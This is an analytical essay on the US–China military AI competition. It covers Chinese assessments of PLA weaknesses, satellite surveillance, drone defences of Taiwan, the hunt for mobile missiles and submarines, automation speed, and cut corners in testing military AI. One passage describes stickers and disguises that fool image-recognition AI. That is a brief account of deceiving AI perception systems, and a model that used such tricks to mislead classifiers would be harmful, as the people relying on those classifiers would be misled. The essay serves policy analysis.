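Bresnick chose the 59 articles because they discussed obstacles, so they are not a survey of Chinese opinion. Since openly criticising the PLA can damage a career in China, he also treated recommendations for future work as evidence of present weakness, although an author may recommend better sensors without thinking the current ones are inadequate. Only 20 of the articles were by people affiliated with the PLA, and even they may not have known about its secret programmes. Another 16 were by engineers and researchers in the arms industry, which stands to gain if Beijing thinks it is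 behind. But the authors were writing for Chinese specialists and had little reason to mislead foreigners.

American warnings have continued in 2026. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti reported in *Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне* (2026) that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in August that China could overtake the United States in technology and so endanger American military superiority. In December Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the armed services and intelligence committees, told a defence conference that over the past year China had been building AI into the network that links its sensors to its weapons "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined" (Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*).

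Rounds has access to classified information, but his quoted remarks gave no measure of the pace. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, had just expressed surprise to the same audience, but about a Chinese test of a missile interceptor in space. The head of Booz Allen, a contractor that specialises in AI and would benefit if Congress took the warning seriously, was also on the panel. Rounds's surprise may be due as much to earlier American underestimates as to Chinese progress, since a country seems to speed up when outsiders correct estimates that were too low.

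A government that knows it is ahead can wait and test its systems properly, but if both sides think they are behind, neither feels able to slow down. If hostility were high, two evenly matched states that each believed they were behind might gamble on technology they did not understand, as the trailing state does in Stafford and colleagues' model.

The same belief could make war less likely in a crisis, because a government that doubts its own AI has less reason to expect victory. But if that government thinks it will fall further behind every year, it may prefer to fight now.

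Newer Chinese writing is not obviously more confident about the overall balance. Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University told Defense News in April 2026 that the open academic literature was "frank" that China could not currently close the gap with the United States. A Taiwan-based analyst told the same publication that China might already be ahead in AI for drone swarms. China's progress in civilian language models has probably raised confidence, but better language models do not fix poor sensors or put paper records online.

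Chinese military researchers' worries about AI may have changed in subject more than in strength. In November Chris Buckley of the *New York Times* reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies and found military researchers afraid that American AI could help find and destroy China's nuclear missiles. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his report. The articles Bresnick reviewed mostly described what the PLA lacked, whereas those Buckley reviewed described what American AI might do to China. However, Bresnick and Buckley chose their articles for different purposes, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend.

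Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that the long-standing promise in the PLA's official newspaper that AI will not replace human commanders may no longer hold. If he is right, rivals could misjudge how the PLA will use AI even if they read the newspaper carefully.

### The case that surveillance reassures

AI could also make rivals less afraid by helping them see each other's forces. Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke make the fullest argument for this, about reconnaissance satellites, in an essay for the Lowy Institute. Most spying stops working once the target discovers it, but satellites are hard to hide from even when a country knows about them, and interfering with them could start a war. An attacker that knows it is being watched cannot count on surprise the way Japan did at Pearl Harbor. A government that expects to see an attack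 coming also has less reason to plan a first strike.

Satellites can also help an attacker choose targets. Early and Gartzke accept this, but argue that when both sides know about an advantage and the weaker side cannot easily undo it, the result is usually a concession rather than a war. A secret advantage is more dangerous because its owner has to use it before the other side finds out.

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) tested whether reconnaissance satellites reduce conflict between states, using data on pairs of states from 1950 to 2010. A pair was significantly less likely to have an armed dispute with many casualties if either state had the satellites, and the effect was especially strong if both did. It reports that the protection against attack remained after accounting for the states' power, distance, alliances and rivalries. But few states had such satellites for most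 of the period, and many of those also had nuclear weapons, so it is hard to be certain that the satellites kept the peace.

The study did not measure the effect of AI, but AI would probably strengthen whatever effect satellites have. Vaynman (2021) explains in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that intelligence agencies collect far more images than their analysts can look at. AI can search them for new factories, troop movements and mobile missiles. It can also compare satellite images with the positions ships broadcast by radio, to find ships that have turned off their transmitters. Language models can sift large numbers of public documents, as Probasco's team did with the PLA's procurement requests. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, according to Allison and Herzog (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear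 Weapons Proliferation*.

An invasion of Taiwan would require China to gather ships, troops, fuel and medical supplies, probably for weeks. If Taipei were confident of spotting those preparations, it would have less reason to treat every Chinese exercise as the possible start of a war. Vaynman argues that states can more easily agree to limit forces they can already watch from outside, because no inspectors need to enter their bases.

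### Where the reassurance runs out

Ukraine was a hard test of this argument. In January 2022, when a SpaceX rocket put a Ukrainian reconnaissance satellite into orbit, an article on Good Authority suggested that watching Russian bases could indicate when and where an attack might come. Russia invaded about six weeks later, after satellites had photographed its build-up for months. The United States had publicly warned of an invasion, but several European governments saw the same forces and doubted that Russia would use them. Good satellite images neither settled what Russia intended nor prevented the attack, though one war does not overturn a statistical result covering six decades.

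China's nuclear forces raise the same difficulty. Zhang (2026) reports in *China's Nuclear Buildup* that the arsenal has more than doubled since 2019. Many people in Washington see this as a sprint towards parity with the United States. Zhang reads Chinese sources as showing that the leadership has shaped the force around its view of its main adversary since the 1960s, and that the adversary has changed. The two sides broadly agree on the number of warheads but disagree about what they are for. A more accurate count would not settle this, because it cannot show whether a state is, in Charles Glaser's terms, greedy or afraid.

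Exposure does not always change a state's behaviour. Commercial satellite images revealed the artificial islands that China began building on a large scale in the South China Sea in 2014 (Defense One, 2016), but China kept building and later put weapons on them.

A more serious objection is that surveillance can also be used to find targets. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, while the United States and Russia each have around 1,800 deployed, according to figures in Stanciuc. China relies on having enough missiles survive a first strike to retaliate. AI that tracks mobile launchers could help verify a limit on them in peacetime, but it could also help destroy them in a war. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* says that too much transparency can undermine nuclear deterrence.

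Early and Gartzke's reply holds only if the weaker side cannot undo the advantage. China is trying to undo it by spreading its missiles among submarines and about 320 desert silos. It began much of this before the recent studies of American AI appeared, so AI cannot be the original cause. But if Chinese leaders come to believe that AI has made those forces easier to find, they will have a clear reason to build more of them.

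In principle, a state could watch for an invasion without being able to target its rival's mobile missiles. An invasion fleet takes weeks to assemble, so daily images would be enough to detect it. A mobile missile launcher can drive away within the hour, so hitting one requires much more frequent tracking. But, as with the drones, the watched state cannot tell which of these tasks the other side's software can do. Vaynman notes that a government could prove the limits of its software only by revealing details it wants to keep secret, and those details might help a rival deceive it.

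Some sources also disappear once people use them. Probasco and colleagues do not say why the PLA requests they studied are no longer online. They may have been deleted routinely, but a military that learned foreigners were reading its requests would have good reason to remove them. By Early and Gartzke's logic, open documents are less dependable than satellite images because the military that publishes them can stop.

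Images are harder to cut off, but a state can still deceive the software that reads them. Vaynman describes research in which specially designed stickers made an AI mistake one street sign for another. Vaynman also cites a US defence researcher who suggested that an enemy might disguise a tank as a delivery truck in the same way. Koller (2019) expects deception to become more important as satellites and AI make the world more transparent.

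Allison and Herzog model a similar contest between secret nuclear programmes and the agencies trying to find them. They give each side an illustrative score and subtract the ability to detect from the ability to hide, so the hider has the advantage when the result is above zero. Detection starts at 50 and hiding at 20, which gives −30 and puts detection ahead. In the model, commercial AI steadily improves hiding, while detection improves in jumps, as it did after inspectors discovered Iraq's secret programme in 1991.

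Nuclear inspectors start with an advantage over a country hiding a weapons programme, because making the material for a bomb takes large plants or gives off traces they can detect. The closest thing military AI has to uranium is the huge data centre needed to train a leading model. A navy can develop software that recognises ships without one, and a country hiding that kind of programme would probably start with the advantage.

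## Whether AI favours attack or defence

A country that cannot tell what its rival's drones can do may still feel safe if it is confident it can stop them. The competition should slow down if AI makes defending cheaper than attacking, because Taiwan, Japan and China can then all guard their own coasts, and speed up if AI makes attacking cheaper.

A weapon that helps the defender can also give the attacker a reason to strike first. A missile battery near a beach makes an island harder to invade, but only if it survives the first day of the war, so an invader has a reason to begin with a surprise attack on the battery.

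Calcara, Gilli and colleagues argue in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that many writers assume new technology helps the attacker, but few have tested that assumption. They add that research on attack and defence has mostly dealt with land warfare, so it offers little guidance on ships and aircraft.

### How numbers change the balance

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the same weapons can help attackers when scarce and defenders when plentiful. In 1940 the Maginot Line covered only part of France's frontier, partly because of the cost, and the German army went round it. A line along the whole frontier would have been much more than twice as useful as one along half of it.

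Their model of an invasion shows the effect in numbers. Suppose an island has ten beaches, and an invader can land at most 10,000 troops on each. Each defending soldier at a landing beach can stop two invading soldiers. The defender does not know which beaches the invader will choose, so it spreads its troops evenly, while the invader lands as many as it can on a few. The table shows what happens when both sides have the same number of troops.

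| Troops on each side | Beaches attacked | Defenders at each beach | Invaders who break through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 20,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 12,000 |
| 30,000 | 3 | 3,000 | 12,000 |
| 40,000 | 4 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0 |

In the model, the invader benefits at first as both armies grow, because the defender's troops are spread thinly. Beyond 30,000 troops each, further growth helps the defender, and at 50,000 no invaders get through. After that, the defender does not have to match further increases in the invader's army, since even an army of 200,000 cannot land more than 10,000 troops on a beach. This is encouraging for Taiwan, which China heavily outspends. But the model has only one round of fighting, and a real invader would send further waves against defenders who had already taken losses. Garfinkel and Dafoe suspect that more rounds would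 not change the basic pattern, though they have not explored this in depth.

Missile defence does not seem to follow the pattern, because the attacker gains when both sides buy more missiles. Suppose a base fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. On average, one missile in 25 gets through. If the attacker fires 100 missiles, four reach the base. If the attacker has ten times as many missiles and the base ten times as many interceptors, 40 do. The base cannot pack interceptors closely enough to block every missile, because they would interfere with one another.

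Drones might be different because a defensive drone can hover near the target, coordinate with others and take on several intruders in turn. A large enough swarm might therefore close every gap in the target's defences. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this plausible but far from certain.

They find the same rise and fall in cyberattacks. If a program has ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker will know an average of 2.5 flaws that the defender has missed. If each side finds eight, the figure falls to 1.6, and if both find all ten, it is zero. Better tools for finding flaws would therefore help attackers first and defenders later, as long as programmers do not add new flaws faster than defenders find the old ones.

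In all these cases, AI mainly adds quantity by making it cheaper to run more drones or search more code. Whether this helps attack or defence depends partly on how far the build-up has gone. Taiwan's parliament has funded only a fraction of the drones the government wants, so Taiwan may still be some way from filling the gaps in its defences.

### Drones against an invasion fleet

To invade Taiwan, China would have to send ships across about 170 km of open water. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) cites an estimate that the PLA's navy can carry 19,000 troops in one trip. The Allies landed 156,115 on the first day in Normandy. China would also have to use civilian vessels and send its landing ships back and forth, so the earlier Taiwan damaged a landing ship, the more trips it would prevent.

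In June 2024 Admiral Paparo said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into "an unmanned hellscape" if China invaded, to give other American forces time to arrive. Pettyjohn and Campbell of CNAS turn the idea into a plan that Taiwan could carry out alone with tens of thousands of drones. Between 80 and 40 km from the coast, long-range attack drones, drone boats, underwater drones and cruise missiles would damage ships and make them use up their interceptors. From 40 km to 5 km, sea mines would slow the landing craft and force them into channels where attack drones could hit them. Short-range drones would cover the last 5 km and the beaches.

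Much of this needs only simple AI. The weapons would have to steer themselves because China would jam radio and satellite navigation, but they would not need to tell ships apart, because they would attack any they found. An underwater drone could count several ships as they passed, then explode under a later one that might be more valuable.

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that a raid by 100 one-way attack drones and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles would damage about ten ships. The drones alone would hit two or three. Most of the damage would come from a missile that entered service in the 1970s, with the drones helping by drawing fire. China has more than 140 major warships. At that rate, Taiwan would need 14 raids, with 1,400 drones and 700 Harpoons, to damage 140 ships, even if no two raids hit the same ship. Taiwan could stop a landing without damaging them all, but weapons that attack any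 ship they meet would also waste shots on decoys and militia boats.

The attacker has the advantage before the invasion fleet sails. Pettyjohn and Campbell expect the PLA to begin with jamming and cyberattacks, followed by thousands of air and missile strikes. They accept that Taiwan could not stop the ballistic missiles or do much to limit the damage. They want Taiwan to hide, harden and move its launchers instead, since PLA aircraft would struggle to find small mobile targets. AI could make those targets easier to find. Software that spotted a truck-mounted launcher in drone footage within seconds would give the PLA a better chance of hitting it before it drove away. The most important AI in an invasion might therefore be the attacker's, used before any landing ship left port.

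American air bases in Japan and Guam are just as exposed, and they cannot move. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon writes that Chinese missiles are already a big problem for American forces in the western Pacific. Better AI targeting could help China disable those forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Fearon thinks mobile launchers, submarines and dispersed bombers would be much harder to find, provided the United States has time to adapt.

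Cheap drones add to the danger. *Countering the Swarm* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) says they will probably be an unavoidable threat to American forces in any future conflict. FlightGlobal reports an earlier CNAS warning about China's commercial drone industry, which has no equal in Taiwan or the United States. Unless US troops were already on Taiwan, their drones would also need a longer range than Taiwan's, so they would cost more and there would be fewer of them.

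The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving Counter-Intervention Capabilities* (2024) reports that the United States and its allies are responding by improving their missile defences, planning to spread their forces over more places, and building up their ability to strike China's forces. Spreading out threatens nobody, but a better ability to strike Chinese launchers could persuade Beijing that it has to fire first.

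According to Easton (2026), in *Crossing a Hellscape*, China's defence ministry spokesman said American supporters of the Hellscape idea should prepare to "burn in hell". Many Chinese military experts took the idea more seriously and proposed lasers on ships, better intelligence and electronic warfare, and attacks on American supply lines. These are only proposals, but lasers would suit the threat well. They run on electricity, so a ship using them to shoot down drones would not run out of interceptors, and Taiwan's cheapest weapons would lose much of their value.

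### What the war games found

The best-known published wargame of an invasion is CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023). It used fixed rules, based on past campaigns and weapons data, rather than anyone's opinion to decide who won each battle. Its designers ran the game 24 times, three times with the scenario they thought most likely and the rest with different assumptions.

In most runs of the game, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the landing. But both sides suffered heavy losses, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the United States lost large numbers of ships and aircraft and quickly used up its long-range munitions. Missiles destroyed most of these aircraft on the ground. The defender therefore had the advantage against ships, while the attacker had it against airfields. The game relied mainly on missiles, submarines and bombers, so neither advantage depended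 on advanced AI.

The results of wargames about drones vary more. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* describes US Air Force games, some run with outside organisations, in which swarms of fairly cheap, networked and highly autonomous drones were decisive in defending Taiwan. Garlauskas, Holliday and colleagues (2026), in *Aquatic Tiger*, tested long-range underwater drones and found them useful but not decisive. The drones did well at watching for an attack, clearing mines and swarming ships in narrow passages, but they were vulnerable in the shallow Strait. They also had to be used in large numbers and as part of a broader operation.

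The two results may both be right, because one concerns aircraft and the other submarines. The Air Force also had an interest in finding that aerial drones were decisive. A war game's designers must decide in advance how often a drone finds its target despite jamming, and nobody has good evidence for that number in a war between China and the United States.

China might also choose something other than an invasion. In August 2025, 25 experts met at Syracuse University to plan an attack on Taiwan from Beijing's side. War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (2025) reports that the exercise raised doubts about the scenario that dominates American planning, a huge landing with early strikes on American bases. CSIS's *Lights Out?* covers 26 runs of a blockade wargame. Such a blockade might begin with Chinese coast guard and militia vessels boarding merchant ships.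 Peck's *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025) quotes the CSIS report's conclusion that energy is the weakest part of Taiwan's resistance to coercion.

Drones for sinking landing craft would do little against a blockade. Taiwan would need tankers to reach its ports, so it could not release weapons that attack every ship they meet. If AI makes an invasion harder without making a blockade harder, Beijing may prefer the blockade.

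### How far Ukraine is a guide

Evidence from the land war in Ukraine mostly favours defence. The Institute for the Study of War's *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (2026) says attack drones and drone-directed artillery have kept both armies from mounting large mechanised offensives. Troops and vehicles that cross open ground are soon seen and hit. The institute nevertheless thinks drone-directed artillery would probably not be enough against the PLA, and it wants Taiwan to combine drones with traditional weapons.

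Distance is one reason to be cautious about applying lessons from Ukraine to Taiwan. The small drones that have done much of the damage in Ukraine usually fly between a few kilometres and a few tens of kilometres. The MERKÜT, which Pakistan is buying, has a range of 8 km. A drone with that range, launched from Taiwan's coast, could reach landing craft on their final approach but not the larger ships behind them.

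The Black Sea is a closer comparison. Reichardt (2026), in *Towards a Layered Denial Strategy*, describes how Ukraine used cheap, adaptable drone boats to challenge a much stronger Russian fleet and disrupt its blockade. The boats have sunk large warships. Reichardt considers what Taiwan could learn from this about responding to an invasion, a limited quarantine or a full blockade.

But Russia could not easily replace its losses, because Turkey had closed the straits into the Black Sea to warships. China has the world's largest navy, and its shipyards would be close to the fighting. Ukraine also had months between major attacks to improve its boats, whereas a landing on Taiwan might succeed or fail within weeks. Ukraine's allies can also send it new drones by road and rail. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* explains that resupply would not work for Taiwan in the CSIS invasion game,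 because Chinese ships, aircraft and missiles would cut the island off. Taiwan would therefore have to fight with whatever it had at the start.

The war has also shown how drones can help an attacker. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones, smuggled deep into Russia in trucks, to hit bombers at several airfields, including some that can carry nuclear weapons. Distances of thousands of kilometres did not protect the aircraft, and surprise mattered more than the quality of the drones. The attack is a warning to air forces about the danger to their own airfields, in addition to the war's lessons about stopping tanks.

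### What long-range targeting does to the Pacific

Charles Glaser argued in 2011 that the Pacific Ocean and nuclear weapons keep the US-Chinese security dilemma mild. He thought no foreseeable growth in Chinese power would overcome these protections for the United States.

Glaser thought this picture still held, though American alliances with Japan and South Korea complicated it. He saw Taiwan as more dangerous. If the United States improved its targeting and missile defences to keep its ability to defend the island, Beijing might see this as hostile, and a conventional and nuclear arms race could follow. He suggested that Washington consider gradually backing away from its commitment to Taiwan.

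AI does not weaken Glaser's argument about the two homelands and may strengthen it. At 30 km/h, a fleet takes about six hours to cross the Taiwan Strait and about two weeks to cross the Pacific. Better sensing would make each day of the Pacific crossing more dangerous.

In attacks on bases and ships near the rival's coast, AI matters more against the ships, because they move. An attacker can hit an air base with coordinates from a map, so AI is not essential for that. A warship can travel more than 120 km while a cruise missile flies 2,000 km, so the attacker has to find the ship again before the missile arrives. Software that quickly combined data from satellites, drones and radio receivers would make this easier.

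China has the most to gain, because American ships would have to come towards its coast to defend Taiwan. But Chinese ships around the island would be just as exposed to American and Japanese missiles. Each navy might find it easier to keep the other out of these waters than to use them itself. The American and Chinese mainlands would then stay safe from invasion, but American promises to Taiwan and Japan would be weaker, because they depend on moving forces through the most dangerous waters.

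Fearon guesses that AI will favour defence in conventional war, because an attacker has to leave cover to take territory and better surveillance makes that more dangerous. He also expects the threat of hacking to make governments less confident that any complicated operation will work. If both sides lose confidence about equally, war could become slightly less likely. But if only one side could disable the other's communications, it would be more confident that an attack would work.

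### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if some would survive it. Missiles on submarines and trucks survive by staying hidden, which AI could make harder because it is good at searching.

To find a submarine, a navy would collect sound from seabed microphones, ships and underwater drones. Software would try to separate the faint noise of the submarine's machinery from waves, whales and merchant ships, then compare readings from several sensors to locate it. The navy would have to keep following the submarine, because a position a few hours old is of little use. On land, radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness. AI could search the images for trucks of the right shape and compare them with roads, tunnels and radio signals. The attacker would then have to destroy all the submarines and trucks at almost the same time.

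Even an imperfect ability to find missiles could give a rival a reason to build more of them. Suppose a state has 100 missiles and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, five survive. If better sensing raises the chance to 99%, an average of one survives, and the state would need 500 missiles to have five survivors again. It might build them even if the attacker had bought the sensors for another purpose.

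Underwater drones that listen for an invasion fleet might also detect China's missile submarines leaving port. Those submarines have to pass between islands to reach the open Pacific, and the underwater drones in the Aquatic Tiger game showed promise in such passages.

Fearon doubts that even AI much cleverer than people could make a disarming first strike reliable. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. In the example above, even a 99% chance of destroying each missile gives the attacker only a 37% chance of destroying all 100, and less than a 1% chance if there are 500. This assumes that each missile's survival is independent of the others'. One discovery, such as a way to hear a whole class of submarine, could expose many missiles at once, which is a good reason to own several kinds of launcher.

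The defender can also make the search harder by adding decoys, moving launchers at random, and disconnecting its command systems from outside networks. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining so much sensor data may be a problem no computer could solve in the time available. Radio waves and light do not travel far through seawater, which also helps hide submarines. If the oceans did become transparent, Fearon notes, countries could move their submarines to lakes where no enemy could hunt them, such as Lake Superior for the United States and Lake Qinghai for China.

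These are strong arguments against a perfect first strike, but a government with a small force may also fear an imperfect one. If an attack destroyed all but five of its missiles, the other side's defences might stop those five. Fearon replies that missile defence faces even worse problems, because missiles can change course or travel with decoys, and a state can deliver a bomb in other ways. Russia has developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. But some of these remedies are themselves frightening. For example, hiding bombs in a rival's harbours would give a state a secure deterrent, but it would terrify the rival if it found out.

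So second-strike forces will probably survive AI, but only because their owners keep spending to protect them. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a first strike could make governments quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear were unjustified. Fearon considers an attack made out of fear more likely than a planned one.

### Why China is building more warheads

China began much of its nuclear build-up too early for fear of AI to have been the original cause, and the types of weapon also point to other causes.

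A government worried about AI-aided searching would want quieter submarines, decoys and more mobile launchers. It would have less reason to dig some 320 silos in the desert, as China has, because anyone with commercial satellite images can find them. Silos make more sense as a response to an older fear, that the United States could destroy a small force outright. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each silo would need 640, more than a third of those the United States has deployed, and it might not know which silos were empty. But silos would also be useful if China expected its mobile missiles to become easier to find, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely.

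Taiwan gives China another motive. An opinion article in Taipei Times (2025) reports that Chinese officials worry that the United States might use low-yield nuclear weapons against an invasion fleet, and that they want to be able to respond in proportion. The most likely weapon is the DF-26, a missile accurate enough for precision strikes. This motive is unrelated to hiding, and it is also hard to describe as purely defensive because it concerns a war that China would have started.

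In 2011 Glaser thought the United States could still destroy most or all of China's nuclear force, which gave Washington an advantage in a crisis. A Chinese force that could survive an attack would remove that advantage. Beijing would be safer, but it might also take more risks over Taiwan. The same missiles can therefore be useful to China whether it fears an attack or wants to take the island.

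The case that AI has driven China's build-up so far is weak when judged on timing, stated reasons, fit and other explanations. Chinese military researchers do name AI as a danger, but it came too late to explain the first silos and only partly fits the decision to build them. The case would be stronger if China now put much more effort into decoys, concealment and quieter submarines than into silos.

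The United States has less reason to respond than one might infer from the numbers. Glaser argued that no conceivable Chinese modernisation would let Beijing destroy most American nuclear forces, and that still seems right, because the United States keeps many of its warheads on submarines at sea. The PLA's requests for software to recognise submarines would matter here if they led to a way of tracking those boats across whole oceans, but nothing in them suggests that such tracking is close.

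### Which side gains, where and for how long

AI seems likely to make territory across water harder to seize, but it also makes bases, launchers and ships near the enemy harder to protect in the first days of a war. In Jervis's terms, defence may have the advantage in holding ground while each side still gains by shooting first. That would discourage governments from planning wars of conquest but make any crisis more dangerous.

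The judgements in the table are rough, and the time limits are the least certain. Fearon points out that militaries usually take a long time to build a force that can use a new idea, so a country that adapts faster could have an advantage for several years, even if the technology eventually favours neither side.

| System | Side it favours | Distance | How long the advantage might last |
|---|---|---|---|
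| **Sea mines and short-range drones near Taiwan** | Defence | Up to about 40 km | Until ships have cheap defences such as lasers |
| **Long-range drones and missiles against an invasion fleet** | Defence, if the launchers survive | About 40 km to several hundred km | Until stocks run out, perhaps within weeks of a war starting |
| **Missiles and massed drones against bases and ports** | Attack | From close range to thousands of km | Strongest in the first days of a war; smaller once forces have dispersed |
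| **AI-aided targeting of ships** | Whichever side can stay near its own coast | Hundreds to thousands of km | Until decoys and jamming improve |
| **Software that finds flaws in other software** | Attack at first, later perhaps defence | Any | Until defenders find most flaws before attackers do |
| **Searches for submarines and mobile missiles** | The side that is hiding | Whole oceans and countries | Probably decades, if it keeps investing in concealment |

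## Speed, automation and shortcuts in testing

When both sides gain by shooting first, they also gain by deciding first. This gives commanders a reason to hand decisions to software, and defence ministries a reason to field the software before they finish testing it. Either step could make both sides less safe, even if neither side's budget grows.

### An arms race in speed

Scharre rejects the phrase "AI arms race" but warns of an "arms race in speed" in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He compares it to evolution, in which predators and prey can both become faster without either gaining on the other. In 2016 Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary behind the Third Offset, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad".

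Suppose two navies each take 40 seconds to approve a shot, and a person spends most of that time checking the target. One navy automates the check and cuts the time to five seconds, so the other does the same. Neither is now faster than the other, but both have lost 35 seconds in which a person could have caught a mistake. If each navy has 500 tense encounters a year and its software wrongly detects an attack in 1% of them, it will have five false alarms a year. All five could end in a shot, compared with one if people were still checking and caught the other four.

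In stock markets, trading programs that act within milliseconds have already contributed to "flash crashes", or sudden plunges in prices. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too fast. No regulator can halt a fight between two navies, so their governments would have to arrange a pause themselves.

How far the competition goes will depend on how much of a war is decided in seconds. A ship under missile attack has no time to consult anyone, and navies already let machines fire in that situation. But saving half a minute matters much less when preparing an invasion or maintaining a blockade. Commanders also dislike losing control of their forces. Scharre worries that automation will spread to less urgent decisions because each side fears the other will automate them first.

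### Two uncrewed boats near a shoal

In a hypothetical case, the Philippines and China each send an armed, uncrewed boat to a disputed shoal in the South China Sea. The boats approach head-on, each at 45 km/h, so the gap closes by 1.5 km every minute.

| Distance apart | Time to contact | What happens | Where a person could intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| **9 km** | 6 minutes | Each boat's radar detects the other, and both alert operators on shore | Either operator can turn a boat away or radio the other side |
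| **3 km** | 2 minutes | Jamming cuts both boats' links, and they switch to their stored orders | Nobody can, though commanders chose those orders beforehand |
| **300 m** | 12 seconds | The Philippine boat swerves to avoid a collision. The Chinese boat's software classifies this as ramming and fires | Nobody can |
| **Contact** | Over the next minute | Other uncrewed boats nearby, which share data with these two, also open fire | A commander with a working link can order them to stop |
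| **Afterwards** | Over the next few hours | Both governments learn that they have lost boats | Leaders can decide to leave it there |

The most important human decision comes before the boats leave port, when each navy chooses what its boat should do if it loses its link. A boat ordered to stop and drift would end the incident at 3 km, but the other side could tow it away. A navy that has lost several boats this way may tell the next one to defend itself. Jamming can therefore push a rival towards weapons that need no human permission, even though it looks purely defensive.

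A navy might also deliberately remove the human operator and announce it. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* describes Michael Horowitz's imaginary version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which American ships would automatically fire on any Soviet ship that broke the blockade. If Moscow believed this, it would know that crossing the line meant war. But Washington would struggle to prove that its ships were autonomous, and Moscow might think it was bluffing. The Philippines and China would have the same problem at the shoal, since neither could inspect the other's software.

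### Fielding weapons before testing them

Scharre's main example of a testing shortcut is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. A rotor that descends too quickly can sink into its own downwash and lose lift, a hazard called vortex ring state. The V-22 programme planned 103 tests of this hazard but ran only 33 because of "schedule pressures", according to a congressional watchdog. In April 2000 a V-22 entered vortex ring state and crashed, killing 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than doing as much testing as possible.

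This shows that the US military will cut tests under pressure, but not that a foreign rival causes the pressure, since the V-22's deadline was about money. Scharre argues that fear of a rival would make armed forces accept even more risk, and that AI would make the risk harder to judge. A neural network can fail in conditions its training data did not cover, and engineers cannot find the fault by reading its code. A slow bureaucracy does not guarantee good testing either. The F-35 programme took 25 years to deploy an aircraft, yet the fighter went into production before its first test flight.

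The American government now gives the AI race itself as a reason to hurry. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Imperfect alignment means that AI might not do quite what its users intend. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. It also calls for the latest commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them first. In June, President Trump told the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI even faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026).

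*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on the strategy, argues that it makes oversight a negotiable exception rather than a baseline. The board cannot waive the operational tests that the law still requires for major weapons, but the Pentagon has far fewer people to oversee them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its independent testing office to shrink from 126 civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office was back up to 45 by September. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended.

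The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the cuts in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The remaining staff said that they had to cover more programmes, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Defense News points out that GAO found a risk of this but no confirmed case. The cuts are also weak evidence of a race with China, because Hegseth ordered them before the AI strategy and promised they would save $300 million a year.

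NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the more than 300 Pentagon AI projects under way. Officials on six projects said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, which is partly good news because it shows the teams had looked for them. Officials on four said their project's requirements did not follow the Pentagon's own guidelines on responsible AI, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage.

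Speed and testing do not always conflict. A GAO report of December 2025 notes that problems found during testing have contributed to delays in weapons programmes, and suggests that the Pentagon's testers could help more if they were less reactive. Faults are usually cheaper to fix in a prototype than in a finished weapon. A ministry that feared falling behind might therefore want more early testing.

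### Testing and trust in the PLA

China publishes nothing comparable to GAO's audits, so outsiders do not know how well the PLA tests its AI. An American government commission predicted in 2021 that Russia and China would probably field AI systems after less rigorous testing than the United States would. That forecast may be right, but it is not evidence of what the PLA has done.

The Chinese evidence is indirect. It includes the complaints about testing that Bresnick found and the short deadlines in the PLA's procurement requests, which leave little time for trials at sea. But the American strategy also calls for first demonstrations of its leading projects within six months.

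Lack of trust could make the PLA either more or less willing to automate. The Communist Party wants firm control of its army, which is a reason not to let software decide when to fire, but the PLA's doubts about its own officers are a reason to rely on software more. The less American officials know about Chinese testing, the more easily they can assume that China is skipping it and that the United States must do the same to keep up.

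### Language models in simulated crises

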